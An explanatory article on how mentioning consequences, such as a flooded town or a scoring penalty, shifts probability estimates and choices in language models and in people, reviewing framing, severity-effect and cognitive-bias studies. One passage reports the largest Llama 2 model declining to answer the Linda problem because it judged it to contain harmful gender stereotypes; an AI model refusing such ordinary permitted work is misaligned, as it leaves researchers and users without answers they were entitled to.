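# How mentioning consequences in a question changes the answers AI models give

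## What it means to mention a consequence, and when the answer should change

The wording of a question can affect how language models, the AI programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, answer it. Psychologists have studied the same effect in people for decades. For example, one version of a question might be, "What is the probability that this dam will fail within the next year?" In another version, the same question follows the sentence, "If the dam failed, the water would flood a town of 8,000 people." The added sentence gives no information about the concrete, the spillway or the weather.

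That sentence is a consequence mention, which is wording in a question that describes what follows from an event, an option or the answer, without changing the evidence about what is being asked. It can describe how bad an event would be, present an outcome as a gain or a loss, or announce what will happen after the model answers. Each kind has its own rule for when the answer may change.

### How bad the event would be

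The flood sentence describes severity. Decision theory distinguishes an event's probability, which is how likely it is given the evidence, from its utility, which is how good or bad it would be. A dam with a cracked wall is as likely to give way above a town as an otherwise identical dam above a field. A probability should therefore not depend on how good or bad the event is. In some experiments, however, people give an event a higher probability when its stated outcome is worse, a tendency known as the severity effect.

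The severity of a consequence should still affect decisions. Suppose the dam has a 1% chance of failing this year, and a $1 million repair would remove that risk for the year. If a failure would do $10 million of damage to farmland, the expected loss is $100,000, so the repair is not worth the money. If it would do $500 million of damage to a town, the expected loss is $5 million, so the repair is worth it. An adviser should recommend the repair only in the second case, but give the same 1% estimate in both.

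### The same outcome as a gain or a loss

A question can also change how an outcome is described without changing the outcome itself. An evacuation plan for 1,000 residents might "save 900 people" in one version and "leave 100 people to die" in another. *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, a 1986 paper by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, presents the standard example, a choice between surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer. In one version, 90 of 100 surgery patients live through the operation and the period after it, and 34 are alive after five years. The other version gives the same results as deaths, with 10 of the 100 dying during that first period and 66 dying within five years.

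The relevant norm is what Tversky and Kahneman call invariance, the principle that equivalent descriptions of the same choice should lead to the same preference. They list it among four principles behind the theory of rational choice, and note that all theorists accept it, though many have challenged the weakest of the four.

Tversky and Kahneman treat two descriptions as equivalent if the person choosing would, on reflection, regard them as the same problem. "The plan saves 900 people" may fail that test if a reader takes it to mean at least 900, or wonders what happens to the other 100. An experimenter can avoid this by stating both numbers in both versions and changing only their order, but this also weakens the contrast.

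### What will follow from the answer

Some questions mention a consequence of the answer itself. For example, test instructions may say how many points the model loses for a mistake, or an official may say that the town will evacuate if the model's figure exceeds 5%. The model then has to decide whether to answer at all, a decision the plain question did not raise.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), a study of models under stated scoring rules, includes an instruction of this type. It tells the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a correct answer earns 1 point, a mistake loses 3 and "I don't know" scores 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the expected score for answering is p − 3(1 − p), or 4p − 3, which is above zero only when p exceeds 0.75. For any threshold t, the matching penalty is t/(1 − t). The instruction corrects a version in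 an earlier preprint that set the penalty at 2. Under that penalty, the points rewarded answering from about 67% confidence, which conflicted with the stated 75% threshold.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses the same rule on a different scale. At a threshold of 0.85, a correct answer earns 0.15, a mistake loses 0.85 and declining earns zero, so answering has an expected score of p − 0.85, where p is the chance of being right. A model with an 80% chance of being right should answer under the first study's rule and decline under this one. If asked how likely its answer is to be correct, it should say 80% in both cases, because the penalty for a mistake should affect whether it answers but not its estimate of being right. By the same reasoning, the official's 5% trigger is a reason to estimate carefully, but not to shade the estimate up or down.

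A question can steer the answer without mentioning a consequence. In *Framing QA*, Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's account of a legal problem and asked, in one version, whether it was a "courts" question and, in another, whether it was a "consumer" question. Each wording suggests a possible answer but predicts no outcome. Their definition of a framing effect still applies to questions that mention consequences. It covers only changes in the answer that occur while the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay the same. That condition is harder to meet than it seems when the question is about a real dam.

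### When a changed answer is correct

A mention of the town may carry evidence about the dam. The Oklahoma Water Resources Board, on its page *Dam Safety*, requires a registered engineer to inspect a dam every year if its failure would probably kill people. The interval is three years if the danger is economic loss or disruption of lifeline facilities, and five years for low-hazard dams. Hawaii's Department of Land and Natural Resources, in *Hazard Classification*, stresses that the rating does not indicate how likely a dam is to fail or what condition it is in. But the rating determines how often a dam is inspected, so it can affect whether cracks are found.

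Suppose half the dams in a region stand above towns, are inspected yearly and have a 0.5% annual chance of failure, while the other half stand above fields, are rarely inspected and have a 1.5% chance. Someone who knows only that a dam is in the region should put its annual chance of failure at 1%. Someone who also learns that there is a town below it should say 0.5%. Mentioning the town correctly halves the estimate, even though it seems to be only about the consequences of a failure.

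The presence of a town below a dam can also be evidence that the dam is more likely to fail. *The Hazard Classification of a Dam Can Change Over Time* explains that federal guidance assigns a dam's hazard class by the consequences of failure, not by the dam's present condition. If people build houses below an old dam, its class can rise while its design remains one that engineers once thought good enough for farmland. A knowledgeable forecaster could then reasonably raise the estimated chance of failure, so neither a higher nor a lower estimate is enough to establish a bias. Researchers can avoid this problem by including the same evidence in both versions of the question, such as the same inspection record and engineer's estimate, so that mentioning the town adds no information about the chance of failure.

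Mentioning a consequence may also change which event the question is about. "Will the dam fail?" and "Will the dam fail and flood the town?" have different correct answers. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 dams like this one fail in a year, and that 6 of those failures flood a town, while in the other 4 the reservoir is low or the water spreads over fields. The probability of failure is then 1%, and the probability of failure with a flooded town is 0.6%. The second figure is the first multiplied by the chance that a failure floods the town, here 0.01 × 0.6. The two would be equal if every failure flooded the town, but the combined event can never be more probable, because every failure that floods the town is also a failure. A small change in wording, to "If the dam fails, what is the chance that the town floods?", makes the correct answer 60%, a hundred times the probability of the combined event.

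People often judge an event to be more likely when a detail is added, although an added detail can't raise the probability. In April 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked 245 students to estimate the chances of events in the following year. Half judged a massive flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average estimate was 2.2%. The other half judged an earthquake in California causing a flood that would drown more than 1,000 people, and their average was 3.1%. The same researchers found this kind of error among 115 participants at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. These participants put the chance of a break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union at 0.14%, but the chance of that break together with a Russian invasion of Poland at 0.47%. The added details in these questions were a cause and a companion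 event, not consequences, but the same rule applies to consequences.

Models can give inconsistent probabilities even when a question mentions nothing terrible. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths asked four models, the strongest of them GPT-4, about events such as rain and cold on a random day in England. The chance of rain plus the chance of cold without rain should equal the chance of rain or cold. The models' answers broke rules like this one in much the same way that people's do. Those models are old now, but the result is a reason for caution when a model rates "fails and floods the town" as more likely than "fails", because the horror of the flood is only one possible explanation.

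### How a model arrives at its answer

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token given the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. The higher a setting called temperature, the more often the model picks less probable tokens. Near zero, it almost always picks the most probable one. These token probabilities are different from a probability the model states in its answer. When a model writes "3%", that figure is text picked in the same way, and "5%" may have been nearly as probable.

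A base model is a language model trained only to continue text. Developers turn it into an assistant through post-training, which is further training on things like example conversations, people's ratings of replies, and tasks with checkable answers. A reasoning model has also learned to write out intermediate steps before it answers. It might list the usual causes of dam failure, recall a base rate and adjust it, so its final figure depends on those steps as well as on the question. All of these models take in the flood sentence the same way they take in any fact about the dam's condition. The procedure doesn't separate consequences from evidence, so a model that separates them has learned to do so.

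### Why one pair of answers proves nothing

Suppose a model gives an event a 40% chance in the plain version of a question and 43% when the question mentions a disaster. The three-point difference could be random variation rather than an effect of mentioning the disaster, since the model might well have answered 43% if asked the plain version again.

Fezzi (2026), in *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts*, measured this run-to-run variation by asking four current models six times, in identical words, how likely each of 150 cancer drug trials was to be completed. For the typical trial, the answers had a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. The difference between two single answers that each vary this much has a standard deviation of about 2.8 points, so over a quarter of pairs would differ by three points or more even if the added sentence had no effect. With 50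 runs of each version, the standard deviation of the difference between the averages drops to about 0.4 points, and a three-point gap would be hard to attribute to chance.

The amount of noise depends on the model and the task. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts* (2026), five complete runs of a forecasting system built on GPT-5.4 differed by about 4 points on the same measure. One of Fezzi's models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, jumped between 0 and 100 on about a fifth of the trials, so a single pair of its answers could show a huge but false effect in either direction. Zhu and Griffiths found that answers near 0 or 1 vary less than answers near the middle. For a dam with a 1% chance of failing, the noise in points is probably smaller, but so is any shift one would be trying to detect.

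A model's answers can be highly consistent overall, yet they may still vary enough to hide the effect of one added sentence. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) collected three forecasts from identical input for each of 6,075 survey responses. About 96% of the variance was between responses, and the other 4% was between repeated calls. That 4% corresponds to a standard deviation one fifth as large as that of the whole set of forecasts. Variation of that size hardly matters for telling an optimistic forecast from a gloomy one, but the effect of one added sentence could be smaller.

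Setting the temperature to zero does not reliably solve the problem either. Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines sent a model the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different texts (*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, 2025). All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The responses differed because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the size of a batch changes the order in which the chips add numbers. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change the word the model picks when two are almost equally likely. Once the engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 texts matched. Ordinary users cannot do this on a company's servers, and for Claude Opus 5.5, as Fezzi notes,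 they cannot set the temperature at all.

The model may change between two questions. Fezzi requested Gemini 3.5 Flash by name and found that Google was answering with Gemini 3.6 Flash. It ranked the trials noticeably better than the model that had answered under the same name in a collection some days earlier. Anyone who asks the plain version of a question on Monday and the flood version on Friday may be comparing two models.

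Repeating the runs removes only the random part of the difference. A difference that remains after 50 runs could still come from the second version's greater length, the word "town", or what the town implies about inspections. A fair test therefore needs many different questions, with both versions of each run over the same period in random order. It also needs a control version with a harmless sentence of similar length, such as one about the view from the top of the dam.

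## What people do when a question mentions consequences

To judge whether a model responds to mentioned consequences as people do, we need to know the direction and size of the human effect. The size varies widely with the kind of question. In the best-known experiment on gains and losses, changing the wording moved the share of people choosing the safe option by 50 percentage points. When researchers describe an event's outcome as worse and ask how probable the event is, people's estimates have risen by roughly 3 to 9 points in some experiments and not at all in others. A model whose estimates rose by 30 points would be shifting in the same direction as people, but by much more.

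### Probability words

Much of the early evidence for the severity effect concerns phrases such as "possible" and "a slight chance". Weber and Hilton (1990), in *Contextual Effects in the Interpretations of Probability Words*, asked people what probability a doctor had in mind when using such a phrase. Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, describe one of these experiments, in which the doctor used the same words for warts, stomach ulcers and skin cancer. At first, people gave lower probabilities for the more serious conditions, which is reasonable because serious illnesses tend to be rarer. After the researchers told participants that the conditions were equally common, the probabilities rose with severity but fell again for life-threatening conditions.

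Patt and Schrag's own experiment has the same problem with base rates. They told some of their 152 students that a forecaster had called an event near Boston "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Students most often took this to mean 1–10% for a devastating hurricane and 10–33% for September snow flurries. A severity effect alone would produce the opposite pattern, but the students may have thought that such hurricanes were rarer than the flurries.

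In 2011 Harris and Corner kept the event the same and changed only its consequences. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues, 2024) summarises the result. Everyone read that a rise in sea level was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". Some were told the rise would make an island disappear, and others that high cliffs would keep the island safe. People took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the island would disappear. Both groups were judging the same rise, so its rarity cannot explain the difference.

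People may also hear a word like "possible" as a tactful way to break bad news. *Tactful or Doubtful?* (Bonnefon and Villejoubert, 2006) asked 810 adults in France to imagine their doctor saying that they would "possibly" suffer from insomnia or from deafness, two conditions that are about equally common there. On average, participants took "possibly" to mean a 59% chance of insomnia and a 67% chance of deafness. Most (60%) thought the doctor was breaking the news of deafness gently, while 17% thought so about insomnia. Among the 295 people who thought the doctor was just unsure in both cases, the averages were nearly equal, at 57% for insomnia and 56% for deafness. The researchers did not assign people to these groups at random, so the comparison suggests, but does not prove, that tact explains the difference. Tact also cannot explain a severity effect when nobody is breaking news.

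### Estimating a chance in plain view

To rule out both tact and base rates as explanations, Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, showed people the probability visually. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, too many to count quickly, with each cell standing for an apple tree. They estimated the chance that a farmer's daughter, picking at random, would get a bad apple. One group read that the bad apples were fatally poisonous, and the other read that they were sour. Both groups saw the same grids, in which bad trees made up less than 5%, half or more than 90% of the orchard.

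People gave higher estimates when the apples were poisonous, and did so again in two repeat experiments, but the effect was small. *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009), a doctoral thesis with the full results, gives statistics that imply average differences of about 5, 3 and 3 percentage points. Severity accounted for 9% of the variation between participants in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third, as the number of people rose from 73 to over 200. Early small studies often overstate an effect, so the later figures are probably the better guide. Two single answers from one model can also differ by about 3 points by chance.

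A different story produced no effect. A pilot had to drop a bomb somewhere inside a circle on a map, and participants estimated the chance that it would miss the river and hit land, which was either a crowded city or empty fields. Estimates were about the same in both versions, first with 61 people and then with 110. Both experiments are in the thesis, but the 2009 paper reported only the other five in the series, which makes the effect look more consistent than it was.

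Harris suspected that the relevant difference between the stories was whether anyone could still act. The farmer could keep his daughter out of the orchard, but the bomb was going to fall whatever anyone estimated. In another experiment, all participants read about poisonous apples. Some read that the farmer was deciding whether to put up an electric fence and wanted their estimate to help him choose. Others read that he could do nothing more. The first group's estimates were about 3 points higher on average, but the gap disappeared when nearly all the trees were poisonous.

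In the last experiment in the series, people made estimates about debris falling from air force training flights over either a town or wasteland. Their estimates were higher for the town when the air force was still choosing a site, but not when it had no alternative. However, the difference in this effect between the two situations was not statistically significant, so the experiment provides weaker support than the fence experiment.

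### Why a high estimate can be the sensible one to report

Harris attributes these results to asymmetric loss, meaning that an error in one direction does more harm than an equal error in the other. If the farmer underestimates the danger, his daughter may die, whereas overestimating it may lead him to build a fence he did not need. Someone unsure of the true figure therefore has a reason to report a number on the high side.

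We can calculate the size of the adjustment. Suppose an engineer thinks a dam's chance of failing over the next 20 years is between 10% and 30%, with every value in that range equally plausible, and that each percentage point of underestimation does k times as much harm as each point of overestimation. Let F be the engineer's probability that the true chance is below the reported figure.

Raising the report by one small step reduces the penalty by k units if the true chance is higher than the report, which has probability 1 − F, and adds 1 unit if the true chance is lower, which has probability F. Raising the report is therefore worthwhile as long as k(1 − F) is greater than F. The two are equal when F = k/(1 + k), so the best report is the one that the engineer believes has a k/(1 + k) probability of being above the true chance. Statisticians call this the k/(1 + k) quantile.

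If both kinds of error are equally bad (k = 1), the best report is the median of the engineer's belief, 20%. If underestimating is four times as bad (k = 4), the best report is the 80th percentile, 26%. The engineer's belief is the same in both cases. The adjustment shrinks with better evidence. If an inspection narrowed the range to 18–22%, the best report at k = 4 would be 21.2%. If no decision depends on the figure, errors do no harm and there is no reason to adjust it.

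Reporting 26% can still mislead the owner. Suppose a $1 million repair would remove the risk, and a failure would do $4.5 million of damage. At 20% the expected loss is $900,000, so the repair is not worth the money. At 26% it is $1.17 million, and the owner would pay for the repair. The owner would then be counting the damage a second time, because the engineer's estimate already allowed for it. Liefgreen and colleagues make a similar point about weather warnings. People have different thresholds for acting on a warning, so a likelihood that leaves out severity serves them best, if forecasters can estimate it accurately. When forecasters are unsure of the likelihood, the same researchers regard some adjustment as rational if one kind of error would do more harm than the other.

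### Where the explanation fits and where it strains

Asymmetric loss explains why the severity effect appeared for the orchard and not for the bomb. It may also explain some of the mixed results on probability words. According to Harris, people reliably gave higher numbers for more severe events in only four of Weber and Hilton's scenarios. In the most severe of the four, the listener had to decide whether to have a flu shot that might have life-threatening side effects. In most of the others, a doctor simply predicted an illness.

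Asymmetric loss explains later experiments less well. In *Unrealistic comparative optimism* (2017), Harris, de Molière and colleagues described a game to 200 people on a London campus. A player draws a counter four times from a bag of six, one of them red, putting it back each time. In one version the player loses £5 if the red counter comes up at least once, and in the other no money is involved. The average estimate of the chance of drawing red was 45.7% with the £5 at stake and 37.2% without it, a gap of 8.5 points, or about a third of a standard deviation. No estimate could affect the draw or help anyone prepare for it, so asymmetric loss gives no obvious reason for the gap.

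The correct answer was 52%, because the chance of missing the red counter four times in a row is (5/6)⁴, or about 48%. Both groups guessed too low, but the group with money at stake came closer. A severity effect is a difference between the answers to two versions of a question, and the higher estimate can be the more accurate one.

The same researchers repeated the game with a more convincing procedure, in which people who stood to lose found the £5 note in an envelope and read that it was now theirs. Among the 189 people analysed, the money had no overall effect, though people gave higher estimates when they would lose the money themselves than when someone else would. The researchers had no explanation for the change from the first experiment, but they found no significant difference between the two experiments when they analysed them together, so chance may explain it.

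Professional forecasters are also inconsistent in whether they let severity affect their likelihood ratings. Liefgreen and colleagues ran two studies with a total of 363 weather scientists and forecasters in Southeast Asia. Participants read the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flooding, and issued a warning by ticking a cell in a grid with one axis for likelihood and another for severity, so they could signal a dangerous storm without exaggerating how likely it was. In the pilot study, forecasters in the Philippines chose higher likelihood categories for more severe impacts at the same stated likelihood, but those in Indonesia did not. In the main study, this result reversed, with the effect appearing in Indonesia but not in the Philippines. Of the two countries added for this study, Vietnam showed the effect and Malaysia did not.

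In every country, forecasters who rated an impact as more severe also tended to rate it as more likely. This is weaker evidence, because the researchers controlled the severity in the scenario but not how severe each forecaster thought it was. Base rates may also matter, since a forecaster might reasonably call a 40% chance of a disaster "high" just because such disasters hardly ever happen.

Only 17% to 32% of the forecasters in each country preferred a warning that raised the likelihood category for a severe impact to one that did not. How often they said they would raise the category was also unrelated to how often they had done so. People's own accounts are therefore a poor guide to whether severity has affected their answers.

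Asymmetric loss could change people's beliefs or only the figures they report. Harris leans towards the view that beliefs change, partly because of a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's price limit. Their estimates were biased in their own favour, even though the other side never saw them. When both sides later revealed their limits, some participants decided that their opponents were lying.

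### Wishful thinking

The truck estimates were too optimistic. Wishful thinking is when people rate an outcome as more likely because they want it, or as less likely because they don't. It would lower the estimate for a bad event, while the severity effect would raise it.

Wishful thinking is easiest to find when people guess, bet or support a side. In card experiments from the 1950s, people more often predicted that they would draw a marked card when it would win them something. Later researchers argued that people were making hopeful guesses and knew the odds had not changed. Babad and Katz found that Israeli football fans favoured their own team even when betting. Fans may also notice and remember more good news about their team, in which case they are judging one-sided evidence fairly.

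The evidence is weaker when people estimate a probability from information in front of them. In 1965 Pruitt and Hoge showed participants a series of flashes from two lights and asked how likely a particular light was to flash next. The estimates rose steadily as the payoff for that light went from a loss of 50 cents to a gain of 50 cents. But Harris points out that participants may have doubted that a psychologist would really take their money, and so expected the winning light. In 1995 Bar-Hillel and Budescu collected about 1,300 probability judgments and found that good outcomes were rated more likely than neutral ones in only 30% of them. Harris found no effect in four experiments with good outcomes and visible odds like those in the orchard.

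Other research seems to show that people are optimistic about their own lives. Participants typically compare their risk of something like heart disease with the average person's, on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). The average answer is usually below zero, which many psychologists have taken as a sign of optimism.

Harris and colleagues show that people with perfect knowledge of their own futures would produce the same result. About 6% of people in the United Kingdom get lung cancer. If those 6% knew it, they would answer +3. The other 94%, knowing they were safe, might answer −1, since the average risk is low. The average answer would be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1, or −0.76, even though nobody was wrong. The researchers also found that people rated rare good events as less likely to happen to them than to the average person. Wishful thinking would lead people to rate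 these events as more likely to happen to them, whereas the arithmetic gives the same pattern for any rare event, good or bad. In four experiments that gave people identical evidence about themselves and about someone else, the researchers found no optimism.

If a model responds as people do, mentioning the consequences of a bad event should slightly raise its estimate of how likely the event is, mainly when someone could still act on that estimate. A slightly lower estimate would be closer to wishful thinking, which is harder to find in people when they can clearly see the evidence.

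### The disease problem

Gain-loss framing has a much larger effect on people, but the effect is on their choices rather than their estimates. *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and choose between two programmes. One group of 152 read that the first would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first, safe programme.

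Another group of 155 read about the same programmes, described in terms of deaths. Under the safe one, 400 people would die. Under the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% chose the safe programme. The framing gap is the share choosing the safe option under gain wording minus the share under loss wording, and here it was 50 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman report the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

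Their explanation is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each additional life matters less to them than the one before. Suppose, for illustration, that the value of a gain or loss is the square root of the number of lives, with losses counted as negative. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth about 14.1, and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so the safe programme looks better. In the version about deaths, 400 certain deaths count as −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths counts as about −16.3, so the gamble looks better. The wording reverses the choice by changing the reference point.

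But each description of the safe programme gives only half of the outcome, so some readers may have taken the stated number as a minimum. Part of the 50-point gap may therefore come from how people understood the programmes rather than how they valued the same result.

### Judging a decision by how it turned out

A question can also mention a consequence that has already happened. Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation that succeeds 95% of the time, and the patient dies. If the operation was the best option given what the surgeon knew, the death does not make the recommendation bad. Outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as worse when it turns out badly.

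In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) tested whether the outcome of a decision affects how people judge it. In five studies, undergraduates read about medical decisions or gambles with money and learned how each had turned out. They rated the quality of the thinking, the decision maker's competence, or their own willingness to let that person decide for them. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision maker had. Without this condition, a bad result could be evidence that the decision maker had ignored a warning sign. Outcomes can also affect judgments of intention. In an experiment by the philosopher Joshua Knobe, people were more likely to call a side effect intentional when it was harmful.

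The first of Baron and Hershey's studies had only 20 participants, and each judged both good and bad outcomes. People who see both versions can notice what has changed, and may either correct for it or guess what the experimenter expects. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the study with 692 people, none of whom judged both. They registered their plan in advance and again found that people rated decisions more favourably when the outcome was good.

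## Four views of why models' answers move

A language model that gives a higher estimate when a question mentions a flooded town may behave like the people in the orchard experiments, but the cause could be different. There are four main explanations. Models may have learned the sensitivity from human writing, or post-training may create it or set its direction. The results may mostly reflect the use of famous test problems and models' reactions to the prompt's format. Or the shift may be a sensible reading of the question, because people usually have a reason for their choice of wording.

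### Learning from human writing

People who mention that a dam stands above a town probably go on to write about danger more often than people who mention a field. A base model that predicts such text well will tend to continue the description with the town in a more worried tone, and may also write a higher number. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue more generally, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, that human habits of judgment affect which words occur together, so a model that learns to predict words picks up those habits even if no text describes them explicitly.

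Some of the earliest evidence comes from GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. In *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, Binz and Schulz (2022) gave its largest version, Davinci, 12 short scenarios from the psychology literature. Davinci answered six correctly and made common human mistakes on the other six. For example, after reading that a woman called Linda was outspoken and politically active, it rated "bank teller and active feminist" as more likely than "bank teller".

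Binz and Schulz also repeated the analysis behind prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between risky options. GPT-3 showed only three of the six human biases they looked for. Its preferences changed when a choice was about losses instead of gains, and it preferred guaranteed outcomes to gambles worth slightly more on average. It also gave more weight to the difference between a 1% and a 2% chance than to the difference between 41% and 42%.

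Later researchers tested more models in more situations. In 2024, Echterhoff and colleagues examined five biases, including framing, in decisions about student admissions. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024), Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues tested 20 models for 30 biases using 200 invented management scenarios. In one, a manager at a drug company decides whether to go ahead with a late-stage trial.

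They scored each bias from −1 to 1. In the most common form, a model that chose 5 on a seven-point scale in one version and 3 in the other would get (5 − 3)/5, or 0.4. The average score for framing was 0.41, and most models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3 Haiku, scored between 0.35 and 0.53. Choosing at random gave a score of 0.01. Models from eight developers showed bias in the same direction, which suggests a common source, and human text is an obvious candidate. But developers also use similar post-training methods, so the agreement alone doesn't show which is responsible.

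*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested more directly whether the biases came from instruction data, meaning example requests and replies. The researchers trained different base models on different sets of this data. The models resembled those that shared their pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, more than those trained on the same instruction data, which had only a small effect. Instruction data is just one part of modern post-training, so the result may not hold for later training with ratings and rewards.

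### Changes during post-training

Post-training rewards replies that people rate highly. Raters may prefer an answer that treats a threat to a town as serious, which could teach a model to give higher probabilities whenever a question mentions deaths. Or they may prefer a calm answer, which would push estimates down. This view can explain why two models with nearly the same pretraining might shift in opposite directions.

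In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) looked for three biases in models from the GPT-3, Mistral and T5 families. The first was the decoy effect, in which adding a third option that is clearly worse than one of the original two makes the better option more attractive. The other two were a preference for guaranteed outcomes and belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. The biases were stronger in instruction-tuned models, including Flan-T5, Mistral-Instruct, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

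Later training can also remove human-like errors. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023), in *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, tested 455 people and ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, on short puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. One puzzle asks when a cave was half full of bats if the colony doubles in size every day and fills the cave in 60 days. The tempting answer is 30 days, but the correct answer is 59. The researchers used 150 new puzzles so that the models could not repeat published answers.

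The early, small models mostly gave irrelevant answers and fell for the trap less than 5% of the time. The rate rose to 21% for a mid-sized version of GPT-3 and to between 70% and 90% for the largest versions, then dropped to 15% for ChatGPT-3.5 and zero for ChatGPT-4. People fell for it 55% of the time.

The rise fits the idea that models learn human habits from text, since a model has to follow the puzzle before it can make the human mistake. The fall is harder to explain. OpenAI made ChatGPT-3.5 by further training text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, for chat. Text-davinci-003 had made the mistake 80% of the time. The two models are probably about the same size, so the chat training seems to have caused the fall. But OpenAI had already used human feedback to train text-davinci-003, so both models are post-trained, and comparing them does not show what a base model would do.

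Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that better feedback training and practice on similar puzzles may both have helped. Practice can work quickly, since two solved examples in the prompt raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on one type of puzzle from 2% to 92%. Written reasoning explains only a small part of ChatGPT-4's accuracy. The model usually worked through the puzzles in steps, but when the researchers asked for the shortest possible answer, its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%.

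These results do not clearly conflict with those of Itzhak and colleagues. The bat puzzle has a right answer that a developer can reward, but a choice between two decent products has no right answer. Training might therefore correct errors on puzzles like this one while strengthening preferences in choices like the one between products. But belief bias does not fit this explanation well, because whether an argument is valid also has a right answer.

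### Famous problems and prompt format

An experiment can also produce a shift in a model that has no consistent tendency. In *(Ir)rationality and Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2024) gave 12 reasoning tasks, most of them classics, to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Bard, Claude 2 and three sizes of Llama 2, running each task ten times. If the models had simply absorbed human biases, most of their mistakes should have resembled human ones.

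Human-like mistakes were most common in GPT-3.5, where they made up 21.7% of answers, but another 44% of its answers were wrong in other ways. For GPT-4, human-like mistakes made up only 4% of answers. A model often answered correctly in one run and illogically in the next. The largest Llama 2 gave no answer in 42% of runs, including one where its response was that the Linda problem contained harmful gender stereotypes. The researchers also simplified three tasks in ways that make them easier for people, but only the simplified task about AIDS testing was generally easier for the models too.

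Binz and Schulz found similar fragility in GPT-3. It picked the right cards in a well-known logic puzzle when they appeared in the usual order, but not when the researchers reordered them. It also put the chance that a cab in an accident was black at 20%, although the question said that 85% of the cabs were green and 15% were blue. If changes like these can alter an answer, adding a sentence about a town might alter it by changing the wording, even if the town itself makes no difference.

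It is harder to establish whether the models recognized the problems. GPT-4 named the Monty Hall problem, a puzzle about choosing between three doors, in nine of ten runs of the classic version but in none of the simplified one. The only other task that any model named was the Linda problem, which Bard identified every time. A model could still draw on a remembered answer without naming the problem. More basically, none of the study's tasks compared gain wording with loss wording, so its finding that models' errors can be unlike people's does not show whether the same is true of framing.

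Malberg and colleagues provide the best evidence against this view. They used new scenarios and reversed the order of the answer options in half of the tests, yet the framing effect appeared in nearly every model. Memory of a particular story cannot explain this result. However, they kept the structure of published experiments, so a model might have recognised the pattern in an unfamiliar story.

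Prompt detail matters to some extent. *The Bias is in the Details* (2025) tested 45 models on 220 scenarios that psychologists wrote, and the models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. It reports that more specific prompts reduced bias by up to 14.9%, while larger model size reduced it by up to 39.5%. Malberg and colleagues, however, found no clear link between size and bias.

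Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *CogBias* that answers alone may never show whether a bias is a stable feature of a model or a reaction to the prompt, so they examined the internal activity of Llama and Qwen models. A simple classifier could tell from this activity, with 97.8% accuracy on average, whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a bias. But the two kinds of prompt contained opposite advice, and the classifier may just have detected that. More persuasively, when the researchers altered the activity along the directions they had found, the share of biased answers fell by 26% to 32%, which would be surprising if the biases came only from the format of the prompt.

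### Wording that carries information

A speaker's choice of words can be evidence, in which case responding to it is not a mistake. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage. A listener can learn different things from two logically equivalent descriptions, because speakers use them in different circumstances. For example, people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full.

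The same reasoning applies to medical advice. Suppose doctors would recommend half of all treatments. They quote the survival rate for 80% of the treatments they would recommend and 40% of the rest, and otherwise quote the death rate. A patient should then put the chance that the doctor favours the treatment at 0.4/(0.4 + 0.2), or 67%, after hearing a survival rate, and at 0.1/(0.1 + 0.3), or 25%, after hearing a death rate. A patient who trusts the doctor therefore has good reason to respond differently to the two descriptions. Dentella and colleagues similarly note that physicians may choose a positive or negative description in light of the alternatives.

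A mention of consequences can work this way too. Someone who asks an engineer about a dam and adds that its failure would flood a town may be asking because they have seen a crack.

In an experiment, the researcher assigns the wording, so it carries no information of this kind. But the prompt usually doesn't indicate this, and the model was trained on text whose writers did choose their words. Common scoring methods don't account for this. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026), for instance, counts choosing the favourably described option as framing bias and treats the correct response as the same under any wording.

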